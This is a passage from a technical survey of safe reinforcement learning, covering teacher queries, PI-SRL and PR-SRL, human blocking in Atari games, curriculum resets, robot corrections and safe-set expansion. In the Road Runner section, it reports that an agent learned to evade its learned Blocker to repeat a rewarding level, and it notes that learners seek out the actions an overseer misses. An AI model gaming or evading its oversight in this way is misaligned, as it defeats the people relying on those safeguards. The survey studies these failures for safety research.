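The situation improves if the teacher's policy is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class of policies that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their agent then works as follows:

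1. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy, all equal at first.
2. At each step, with a small probability, it asks the teacher and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise it draws a candidate according to the weights and looks at the action that this candidate proposes.
4. It searches its records for the most similar situation in which the teacher took the same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks. If not, it acts.

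The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance check limits how bad any one mistake can be. With two actions and situations described by $n$ numbers, the regret shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows no faster than $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, apart from constants and logarithms. As $T$ grows, the agent therefore becomes nearly as safe as the teacher, while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

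The bound on the share of steps with a question can fall very slowly. If $n$ is 1, it is $T^{-1/6}$, which reaches 10% after a million steps. With the 12 numbers that describe the hovering helicopter, it is $T^{-1/50}$, which reaches 10% after $10^{50}$ steps. The result proves that learning safely is possible, but it is not an estimate of the teacher's workload, because an agent may need far fewer questions than the bound allows. The guarantee also depends on how safe the teacher is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe teacher exists for some application, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

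In this model an action can cause a catastrophe but otherwise has no lasting effect on the benchmark used to judge the agent. The 2024 paper left open whether the same approach could work in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets, where the agent also has to earn a high reward. The follow-up paper by Plaut and colleagues, which contains the "Heaven or Hell" problem, proves that it can. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even with infinitely many states.

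### PI-SRL: asking when no stored case is near

García and Fernández built an earlier, practical learner that uses a distance check, called PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning). It also assumes that similar states call for similar actions. It stores cases, each holding a state (a list of numbers), the action to take there, and an estimate $V(s)$ of the return that follows. A state is known if the nearest case lies within a straight-line distance $\theta$, and unknown otherwise.

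The learner begins by copying the teacher, which here is a safe but mediocre controller:

1. The memory starts empty, so at first every state is unknown.
2. In an unknown state the teacher acts, and the learner stores the state and the teacher's action as a new case.
3. In a known state the learner takes the action from the nearest case.
4. When the memory is full, the learner deletes the cases it uses least.

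García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between consecutive states while the teacher is in control. For the hovering task, $\theta$ was 0.3 and the memory held up to 49,735 cases.

They had also tried plain cloning, in which the learner stored everything the teacher did. After 100 flights it had 600,000 cases, and it crashed continually. PI-SRL's copy used at most a twelfth as many cases and hovered without crashing, though its average of about −85,000 per flight was slightly worse than the teacher's −78,000. PI-SRL did better than plain cloning because, like DAgger, it collected the teacher's answers in states that the learner's own errors had led to. In DAgger the teacher may only label those states, but in PI-SRL it takes the controls as soon as the learner reaches an unfamiliar state.

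A copy can't do much better than the teacher, so the learner then starts to explore:

1. It flies with its current cases and estimates $V(s)$ for each from the returns that follow.
2. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus random Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$. In an unknown state, the teacher flies until the helicopter is back among known states.
3. After the flight, the learner uses what happened only if the total reward was within 5% of the best flight so far. This keeps crashes and other bad flights out of its memory.
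4. For each known state in a good flight, it calculates
$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$
where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. If $\delta$ is positive, the noisy action did better than expected and replaces the old one. The learner also raises $V(s)$ by a fraction of $\delta$.
5. For each unknown state in a good flight, it stores the teacher's action as a new case.

The known region can therefore grow, move and shrink. The user controls the danger through $\sigma$. García and Fernández advise starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great.

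### What PI-SRL achieved

In the hovering task, García and Fernández tested each value of $\sigma$ in ten runs of 5,000 flights. There were no crashes with $\sigma$ at zero, 0.00009 or 0.0009. At 0.009, the learner flew almost as well as possible but crashed some helicopters while learning. Its total reward was $-7.57 \times 10^7$. The evolutionary method from the 2009 competition crashed more often but scored $-7.13 \times 10^7$, a penalty about 6% smaller.

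Performance at the safer settings was better than García and Fernández suggest when they call it weak. At 0.0009 the total was $-18.01 \times 10^7$, or about −36,000 per flight, which is less than half the teacher's penalty, and no helicopter crashed in any of the ten runs. For someone with one expensive machine, this may well be the best result in the paper. However, ten runs without a crash are still compatible with a crash risk as high as 26% per exploration run.

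They also used PI-SRL to park a simulated car in a garage behind an obstacle. The car earned the most reward with $\sigma$ at 0.09, averaging about 6.1 per trial, less than a third above the teacher's 4.75. At that setting, it hit something in an average of 78.8 out of 500 trials. With $\sigma$ at 0.0009 there were no collisions and almost no improvement. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.9 brought many more collisions and less reward.

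The car did much worse than the helicopter because its better policies lay closer to danger. The teacher drove the long way round the obstacle. To save time, the learner first cut closer to the obstacle and later found a shorter route on its other side, so learning moved its known region towards the danger. In hovering, the best position is the centre of the permitted space, so learning moves the helicopter away from the limits. Learning also led away from the limits when the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. In a set of high-risk runs, 126 failures came in the first 4,000 trials and only 117 in the next 8,000. García and Fernández concede that if the edge of the known region coincides with the edge of the error states, exploration will often lead the learner into an error.

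### Three ways the protection breaks down

A known state is safe only under the conditions in which the learner came to know it. In the parking task, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbed the steering while the learner copied the teacher. García and Fernández then raised the standard deviation to 0.3 and set $\sigma$ to zero, so that the learner added no exploration of its own. Cases that had never caused a collision now did so repeatedly, and with still more noise the car collided in every trial. The learner could not detect the change in the steering, because its state described only the car's position and angle. A worn actuator, or a difference between the simulator and the real machine, could have the same effect.

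A bad starting policy also makes learning worse. When the learner in the hovering task started from cases that occasionally crashed the helicopter, it crashed more often while learning but still became nearly as good as before. When it started from cases that crashed on almost every flight, it crashed many more times and settled on a poor policy. Exploration at the same high $\sigma$ did not hurt performance when the starting policy was near-optimal.

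PI-SRL can still hand control to the teacher too late. The learner has full control up to a distance of $\theta$, and the teacher has full control beyond it. By the time the teacher takes over, the helicopter may already be in a supercritical state, where the teacher can only delay the crash. Koppejan and Whiteson's hybrid crashed a helicopter in a similar way, when its fallback took over on time but could not steady it.

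### Asking more often as the state becomes less familiar

García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sudden switch with a gradual one. Their new learner, PR-SRL, lets the teacher act with a probability that depends on the distance $d$ to the nearest case:

$$\varrho(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k - 1 - k d/\theta}}$$

The parameter $k$ determines how sharply the probability rises. This is an S-shaped curve that they moved to the left by $\theta/k$, so that the teacher steps in sooner. (The paper prints the shift with the opposite sign, but its explanation describes this version.) Applying the formula gives the following chances that the teacher acts at a given step:

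| $k$ | At a stored case | At half of $\theta$ | At $\theta$ | At 1.5 times $\theta$ | Helicopter crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% | None |
| 3 | 12% | 38% | 73% | 92% | None |
| 6 | 0.7% | 12% | 73% | 98% | None |
| 12 | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 73% | 99.9% | Some |

The learner draws again at every step, ten times a second. With $k = 6$, a helicopter that has drifted to 80% of $\theta$ gets the teacher's action on nearly half its steps, so the correction starts well before it reaches the threshold.

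PR-SRL also skips the separate copying stage. It starts with an empty memory, so the teacher does all the flying at first and gradually hands over control as the cases accumulate. When García and Fernández made only this change to PI-SRL, the number of crashes stayed about the same, so the improvement came from the gradual curve.

The crash results in the table again come from ten runs of 5,000 flights each, with $\sigma$ at 0.009, the setting at which PI-SRL had crashed. With $k$ at 6, PR-SRL earned about as much as PI-SRL and crashed no helicopters. With $k$ at 1 and 3, it also crashed none but learned less, because the teacher kept taking over in familiar states. The pattern was the same in a business simulation, where the learner set prices, advertising and other variables for a company competing with five others, and bankruptcy took the place of a crash. No company went bankrupt with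 $k$ at 1, 3 or 6, but some did at 12.

Moving the curve to the left was essential, because without the shift the learner stayed in control too often beyond $\theta$ and PR-SRL still crashed. With $k$ at 12, the shift reduced the number of unknown states in which the learner explored from about 122 to 47 per flight, but it raised the number of known states in which the teacher acted from 483 to 739.

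These are the best safety figures for any learner that improves by its own trials on the hovering task, but they depend partly on earlier accidents. García and Fernández took the value of $\sigma$ from the PI-SRL experiments, where it had given the highest reward but had also wrecked helicopters. They recommend raising $k$ step by step from 1 and stopping once the policy is good enough. An engineer who does this with a real machine won't know whether the next increase will destroy it. All of these experiments took place in simulators.

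The teacher's quality matters in practice as much as in the theory. When the teacher sometimes crashed, PR-SRL also crashed, but less often than the teacher and much less often than PI-SRL. Both learners performed far worse with a teacher that crashed constantly.

The teacher also has to answer frequent requests without tiring. In PI-SRL, about 667 of the 6,000 steps in a flight fell in unknown states, which is more than one request a second for ten minutes. Exploration kept pushing the helicopter out of the known region, so the rate stayed almost constant over the first 50 flights, whereas the theoretical agents ask less and less. No pilot could answer at that pace, so García and Fernández use automatic controllers as teachers.

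All of these learners ask for help when something looks unfamiliar to them, so they can miss dangers that look familiar. Suppose a crack is spreading through one of the helicopter's rotor blades, but its position, speed and orientation exactly match a stored case. The distance is then zero, and PR-SRL with $k$ set to 6 leaves the learner in control more than 99% of the time. A person on the airfield might hear the rotor sound change, but can help only if the system lets a teacher step in without being asked.

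## Letting a teacher interrupt, reset or correct the learner

A teacher who can step in without being asked doesn't rely on the learner to recognise danger, but someone has to keep watch. Engineers also have to decide what an intervention does to the system and what the learner records about it.

### Four ways to step in

- Blocking stops a single action before it takes effect and substitutes a safe one. The learner chooses again at the next step.
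- In a takeover, the teacher controls the system for a while and then hands it back, like a driving instructor with a second set of pedals.
- A reset puts the system into a safe state, perhaps by means that the learner lacks. A parent who catches a child falling off a bicycle and sets her upright is performing a reset.
- Blending carries out a weighted average of the learner's action and the teacher's.

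An automatic shield, which checks each action against a safety rule, can also act as the teacher.

An intervention can make a dangerous action seem safe to the learner. Suppose the learner tips a helicopter into a dive and the teacher levels it out. If the learner records only its own action and the good result, it learns that diving is harmless. To avoid this, it needs a penalty for being rescued, a limit on rescues, or a record of the action the teacher took.

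Blocking can also rule out the best policy along with the dangerous ones. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) identifies when a supervisor can disable actions without changing which policy is best. Its theory assumes the supervisor can disable any action and the agent always complies, but a real teacher may control only some actions.

### Blending the learner's action with the teacher's

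Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, combine the two actions as

$$a = k\,a_E + (1-k)\,a_T,$$

where $a_E$ is the learner's action, including any exploratory noise, and $a_T$ is the teacher's. The number $k$, between 0 and 1, sets how much control the learner has. If the learner chooses 0.8, the teacher chooses 0.2 and $k$ is 0.25, the system carries out $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.35$.

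The same $k$ determines what the learner learns from. Let $a_A$ be the action its policy chose before it added noise $n$, so that $a_E = a_A + n$. After each step, the policy's action moves in proportion to

$$k\,\delta\,n + (1-k)(a_T - a_A),$$

where $\delta$ is again the amount by which the result beat expectations. The first term favours noise that turned out well, and the second pulls the policy towards the teacher. In the example, if 0.1 of the learner's 0.8 was noise and $\delta$ is 0.5, the terms are 0.0125 and −0.375, so the learner almost entirely imitates. As $k$ rises, it relies more on its own results.

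Rosenstein and Barto tested this on a simulated ship that had to reach a goal as fast as possible through a current. The teacher always steered straight at the goal and took 1,111 seconds, compared with 536.6 for the best route. The learner started with no control, and its $k$ rose in the places it visited. With their settings, it gained full control in a place after about 50 visits and gradually lost it in places it rarely visited. The ship reached the goal on the first trial, improved quickly over about 100 trials, and then slowly approached the best route.

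Blending can be dangerous because the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the learner steers left around a tree and the teacher steers right, an equal blend hits the tree. One solution, used in García and Fernández's PR-SRL, is to treat $k$ as the probability that the learner acts, so that the system always carries out one action or the other. Researchers still study averaging. *Composite-Gradient Learning for Shared Control Authority* (2026) develops a learning rule for an agent that shares control with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the system.

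### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could block every catastrophe while an agent learned a video game, and then hand the job to a program:

1. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
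2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. It blocked any action whose predicted danger passed a threshold. They aimed for a threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe, even if it also stopped some harmless actions.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers defined one catastrophe for each game:

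| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Over 10,000, or 0.005 per frame | 0.0001 per frame |

The person could avert all of these by changing the action at the last moment, so they needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to block, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier, after which no action can prevent the loss.

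Blocking therefore reduced Pong's catastrophes to zero. They continued only in a comparison group, whose agents had the same human oversight at first but were later penalised for each catastrophe without being blocked. The penalty exceeded the most an agent could earn in an episode, so entering the forbidden zone was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their rate levelled off above zero.

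Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen receives no more penalties, and training on the rest of the game can overwrite what it learned. It then has to go back there to relearn the danger. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

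To test this explanation, they counted how often a blocked agent still attempted catastrophes. The rate was 0.012 per episode during normal training. Making the agent always take the action it ranked highest raised the rate to 0.079, so random choices were not the main cause. Stopping further learning lowered the rate to 0.003, and making both changes brought it to zero. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need a Blocker permanently.

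The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But in Road Runner, the agent learned to evade its Blocker. The agent could repeat part of Level 1, where it earned more points than on Level 2, by dying at a particular moment. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker failed to detect the danger, probably because this position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

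The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That is still one death every 10,000 frames, which would be far too many if each death destroyed a machine.

### How much human labour blocking needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

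$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs for each observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The labour was this low because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided catastrophes from the start, training a Blocker would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour days. In the harder game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their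 version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

A careful learner rarely attempts anything catastrophic, so a person must watch it for longer to collect enough examples to train the Blocker. One proposed remedy is to train an agent in a simulator to seek out catastrophes, so that the person sees more examples per hour. Another is to call the person only when the agent nears danger or enters unfamiliar territory, but this needs a detector that never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

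Fast systems are also hard for a person to supervise. At 0.8 seconds per observation, a person would need 80 minutes to check the 6,000 steps of a ten-minute hovering flight, and researchers cannot slow down a real helicopter as they can a video game.

### Curriculum induction

A teacher can protect a learner without knowing how to do the task, just as a parent who can't ride a bicycle can protect a child with training wheels, knee pads or a steadying hand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) give the teacher a set of reset controllers, each of which returns the learner to a safe state when the learner enters certain trigger states. The designers still need some local knowledge of the system to build the controllers.

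The teacher's job is to learn which controller to use at which stage:

1. A new learner, the student, starts training under the first controller in the teacher's plan.
2. The teacher measures the student's average return and how often the student needs rescuing.
3. When the return is high enough and rescues are rare enough, the teacher switches to the next controller.
4. At the end, the teacher scores the student's final policy. It uses the scores of all its students so far to choose a better sequence of controllers, and better thresholds for switching, for the next one.

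A student is safe during training if every unsafe state is a trigger state and no single action leads from outside the trigger states to an unsafe one. To keep students from relying on rescues, the teacher also limits them. Let $\kappa$ be the average number of failures per episode that the real task allows, $\kappa_i$ the number allowed under controller $i$, and $\tau_i$ the number of rescues allowed. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a policy that meets both of the teacher's limits also meets the real one if

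$$\kappa_i + \tau_i \le \kappa.$$

Without the teacher, each episode that would have needed a rescue could end in failure. If the real task allows failures in 5% of episodes, a policy that fails in 1% of supervised episodes and needs rescuing in another 4% just meets this limit. The proof does not guarantee that a given student will find such a policy.

The first experiment used Frozen Lake, a grid where the student must reach a goal without falling into water. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways 20% of the time. Two soft resets returned the student to its previous square when it came within one or two squares of the water, and allowed an average of one rescue per ten episodes. A hard reset sent the student back to the start and allowed no rescues.

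Students without a teacher eventually learned sensible policies, but only after thousands of failures. Students with only the hard reset did not explore enough to reach the goal. Those with only a soft reset learned where the goal was but stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would have been fatal without the teacher. After practising on 30 students, the teacher learned to begin with a soft reset and then switch to the hard one. This worked better than using any single type of reset or no teacher.

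The second experiment was Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it can't sense. The teacher had two funnel-shaped boundaries around the approach to the pad, one narrow and one wide. If the craft crossed the boundary, or came down over the pad too fast or too tilted, a reset moved it to a safe state and stopped it. The table gives averages for ten students under each arrangement:

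| Supervision | Failures during training | Success without the teacher | Failure without the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The learned sequence, narrow then wide, reduced training failures by a factor of about 770 and only slightly lowered final performance. It also worked for students unlike those the teacher had practised on. With noisy sensors, students had 2.95 training failures instead of 1,651.9, and 86.7% of their landings succeeded, compared with 85.5% for students without a teacher.

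The figures exclude any failures by the students the teacher practised on. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) criticises the method for needing a pre-trained teacher and for defining safety less generally than is usual. Turchetta and colleagues suggest training the teacher in a simulator first, but the reset controllers must then work on the real system too. They ran both of their experiments in simulation.

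### Corrections on real robots

Researchers have since used human intervention to train physical robots. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms that learn from camera images:

1. A person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times by remote control. The researchers also train a classifier to recognise success, which supplies the reward.
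2. The robot practises while the person watches. When it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the person takes over with a hand-held controller and then gives control back.
3. The learner stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and its own experience. Each update draws equally on the two collections, so corrections have extra influence.
4. The person intervenes less as the robot improves.

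The robots learned to insert memory cards into a motherboard, assemble furniture and a car dashboard, and use two arms to fit a timing belt. Every final policy succeeded in all of its test trials, usually 100 per task. Training took 6 hours for the timing belt and 1 to 2.5 hours for each of the other tasks. Policies trained by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%, although for most tasks they received a similar amount of human correction.

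Luo and colleagues measured the share of each episode that the person was in control. In the tasks they plotted, interventions became shorter and the share eventually fell to zero. With imitation alone, the share did not consistently fall. A low intervention rate could also mean that the person had stopped paying attention, so the successful test trials are better evidence that the robots no longer needed help.

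Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the system inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never managed to assemble the dashboard. It did learn to flip an object in a pan perfectly without corrections. Luo and colleagues advise against frequent long takeovers that finish the task, because the learner then overestimates the value of the states where the takeovers began. Such a state may look promising even though only the person can succeed from it.

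These results are stronger evidence of competence than of safety. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and failing to insert a memory card is a minor failure. For tasks involving contact, a low-level controller also limited the robot's movements, so the person was not its only protection.

*π∗0.6*, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence, applied corrections to a much larger vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. People label each attempt a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network estimates how much time remains until success. The model then trains on all the attempts, with each action labeled by whether it improved the prospects enough. Human corrections always get a positive label.

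This training more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

For assembling boxes, the researchers collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. The number of corrected attempts was the same in both rounds, so it doesn't show whether the robot came to need less help. Some mistakes could be fixed without corrections. A robot that often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing the wrong way reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts, using only labels of success and failure.

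A 2026 successor needs much less practice. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave the large model unchanged and train a small network to adjust its actions. The small network minimises

$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the state, $\tilde a$ is the action that the large model proposes and $\beta$ sets how closely the learner must follow it. Exploration therefore stays near behaviour that already works fairly well. An operator can override the robot at any time, and the correction then takes the place of $\tilde a$ in the stored data.

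In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), each task used between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. The success rate for driving a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. Learning to plug in an Ethernet cable took two hours in all, including 15 minutes of robot data. The median insertion then took 66 control steps, or about 1.3 seconds, compared with 146 for a person operating the robot remotely.

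HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task from the same amount of data, so its perfect scores do not extend to every task. It chose a new action at each of hundreds of steps and received a reward only at the end. Xu and colleagues' learner chose actions for ten steps at a time, which made it easier to connect early actions with the final success.

*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises recent intervention-based methods because they make the robot learn the whole task by reinforcement learning and do not explicitly handle changes in what the camera sees. *RL Token* avoids the first problem because the operator hands over to the small network only for the most precise 5 to 20 seconds of a task. *ReF-HIL* (2026) aims to learn more from each correction and compares its method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks.

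### Tired and mistaken teachers

Watching a machine for hours is tiring, and a person who has seen nothing go wrong may react late. Rosenstein and Barto describe operator fatigue as a problem for virtually all remotely operated robots, but they did not measure it. To reduce it, they let the learner handle short stretches of the task. In a simulated peg-insertion task, the learner could propose movements after 5 to 10 trials, and the operator only had to nudge it towards the right slot.

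A Blocker trained on a person's decisions about which actions to block also makes mistakes. Experiments in the game Road Runner show that a learner may seek out the actions the Blocker misses, because those can earn the most reward.

Teachers can also give wrong corrections. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections, yet their method labels every correction as good. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leave details such as speed to the robot's own practice. Learning from reward can therefore make up for a teacher's clumsiness. It helps less if the teacher fails to stop a fatal action, because the learner finds out that the action was dangerous only from the accident.

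Supervision takes more human time when it has to provide more safety. A few hours of watching were enough for HIL-SERL because its learner needed little data and failures during practice were acceptable. Saunders and colleagues wanted no catastrophes over millions of frames, so they estimated that harder tasks would take months or years of supervision. Besides correcting the learner, people in Amin and colleagues' work still had to label each attempt and reset the scene afterward.

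### When the teacher leaves

A learner that never experiences danger may not learn to avoid it. In Lunar Lander, students under the narrow funnel failed least in training, but without the teacher they crashed in 30.0% of episodes, nearly four times the rate of students trained without one. The funnel had kept them from large parts of the task. The blocked agent in Pong did receive a penalty for each attempted catastrophe, but it kept forgetting and still attempted one about once every 80 episodes. Without the Blocker, those attempts would have succeeded.

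The simplest solution is to keep the protection after training. A Blocker or stall-prevention system can stay on a machine, but a motion-capture laboratory that prevents collisions can't protect a drone outdoors. If designers have to remove the teacher, they can do so gradually. The sequence of narrow and wide funnels reduced the later failure rate to 10.5%, still slightly above the 7.9% for students that had learned without a teacher.

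Learners also need practice at recovering from their own mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that robots improved faster when a person made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. The robots learned to let go of a badly held connector and grasp it again, which they could not have practiced if the person had prevented every poor grasp. Letting a robot explore this way would be unacceptable where the first mistake destroys the machine.

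## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

When the first mistake would destroy the machine, an agent needs evidence that an action is safe before taking it. If similar actions in similar states have similar results, measurements inside a known safe region can provide evidence about points just outside it. The agent can add the nearest of those points to the region, measure safety there, and repeat. This method, called safe-set expansion, certifies an action before the agent tries it, whereas PI-SRL extended its known region by trying noisy actions and keeping the good ones.

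### Certifying points that nobody has tried

A point can be a state, an action in a state, or a setting of a controller. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. The agent starts with a small set of points that its designers know to be safe.
2. It measures safety at points in the set and estimates safety nearby, with error bars.
3. It admits a new point only if the pessimistic end of the estimate is above the limit.
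4. It takes its next measurement where a good result could admit more points, usually where the error bars are widest.

Suppose the measured safety at one point is 3 ± 0.5, the limit is 0, and safety changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Safety at that point could be as low as 2.5, so every point within 2.5 units is safe. Repeating the measurement until the error is ±0.1 extends the radius to 2.9. The agent gains more by moving to a point 2.5 units away and measuring there. If the result is 2 ± 0.5, it can certify everything within 1.5 units of its new position as safe. Its steps get shorter as it approaches danger, because the measurements get closer to the limit.

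The greatest rate at which safety can change is called the Lipschitz constant, $L$. If $\ell(x)$ is the lower end of the error bars at a point $x$ in the set and $h$ is the limit, a new point $x'$ is safe when

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between them.

### From a gas turbine to SafeOpt

In 2008 Hans and colleagues built an early version for their simulated gas turbine. It combines a fallback policy with a safety function, which estimates the lowest single reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then switched to the fallback. The agent doesn't take the action if the estimate is below −1, which counts as fatal. Because the estimate covers everything that happens after the action, it can reveal a supercritical state while the current reward still looks good.

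The agent learns the safety function from its own records. It can also learn a fallback policy, by maximising the lowest reward still to come instead of the sum of rewards:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left(r,\; \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\right)$$

The agent explores in levels. The starting state has level 0, and states discovered by exploring from it have level 1. The agent tries every apparently safe action at one level before moving to the next.

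In two experiments the agent covered large parts of the state space without a fatal step, and the data were good enough to train a policy that matched the best possible average reward of 1.166. One experiment used a fallback learned from only 324 recorded steps. That fallback was less safe than it could have been, so the agent rejected some actions unnecessarily and explored a smaller area. Hans and colleagues left estimating the safety function's error to future work.

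Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, added error bars and a proof. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the setting with the highest reward without ever trying one whose reward is below a threshold. It models the unknown reward with a Gaussian process, which gives each setting a predicted reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The error bars are $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ sets how wide they are and therefore how cautious the algorithm is.

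SafeOpt measures only two kinds of points among those it has certified as safe. Expanders are points where an optimistic result would certify new points as safe. Potential maximisers are points that could still be the best. In each round, the algorithm measures whichever of these points has the widest error bars.

If the reward is as smooth as the designers assumed, then with high probability SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, and after a limited number of rounds it finds a setting almost as good as the best it could safely reach. Sui and colleagues evaluated it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt the patient. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted the algorithm to tune the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft. That version needs no Lipschitz constant because it uses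 the lower end of its error bars to judge whether a setting is safe.

### Requiring a way back

SafeOpt can next try any setting certified as safe, regardless of which one it tried last. A moving agent can't jump between states this way, so it also needs a guaranteed way back, as Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer did.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm that checks that the agent can return from a state before allowing the agent to enter it. The algorithm keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states that the agent may enter. A state joins this set only if it passes the pessimistic safety test, the agent can reach it in one step from the existing set, and a route back exists through certified states. The optimistic set contains every state that might still prove safe.

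The agent explores by going to the edge of the pessimistic set, where one more step would lead to a state that is only in the optimistic set. Among these edge states, it picks the one with the widest error bars. Once its uncertainty has fallen far enough throughout the pessimistic set, it stops exploring and maximises reward inside the set.

Updating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP instead estimates safety by averaging the measurements within a distance $\lambda$ of each state, so it only has to update a few running totals after each step. With $N$ equally weighted measurements nearby, its margin of error is

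$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\right)},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ measures the noise, $|S|$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. More data reduces the noise term but not $L\lambda$, the possible error from averaging over neighbours. With the settings Murali and colleagues used on a grid of 400 squares, the margin is about 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after 100, and it can never fall below 0.08.

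The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. This is much stricter than a limit on average cost. The guarantee requires a safe starting area, a known Lipschitz constant, a finite number of states, and exact knowledge of where each action leads. The guarantee about reward is looser. At those settings, with a reward of at most 1 per step, the final policy could fall about 16 points short of the best safe policy, out of a possible 100.

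In a simulation based on satellite data from Mars, a rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees, which covered a sixth of a 40-by-40 grid. CoLSafe-MDP entered no unsafe squares, while SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, entered one. CoLSafe-MDP's exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states and SNO-MDP 674, but the grid has only 1,600 squares, so the larger figure can't be the number of distinct squares. SNO-MDP also used a rule that stops expansion early, which may account for part of the difference. CoLSafe-MDP needs more steps to expand its set of certified states, which is a drawback if the rover's driving is more limited than its computing.

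### Alternating between the safe zone and the model

Murali and colleagues' rover can predict where each action leads but not which places are safe. For a helicopter, by contrast, engineers can list the conditions that count as a crash, but the agent can't predict exactly how the helicopter will respond to its controls.

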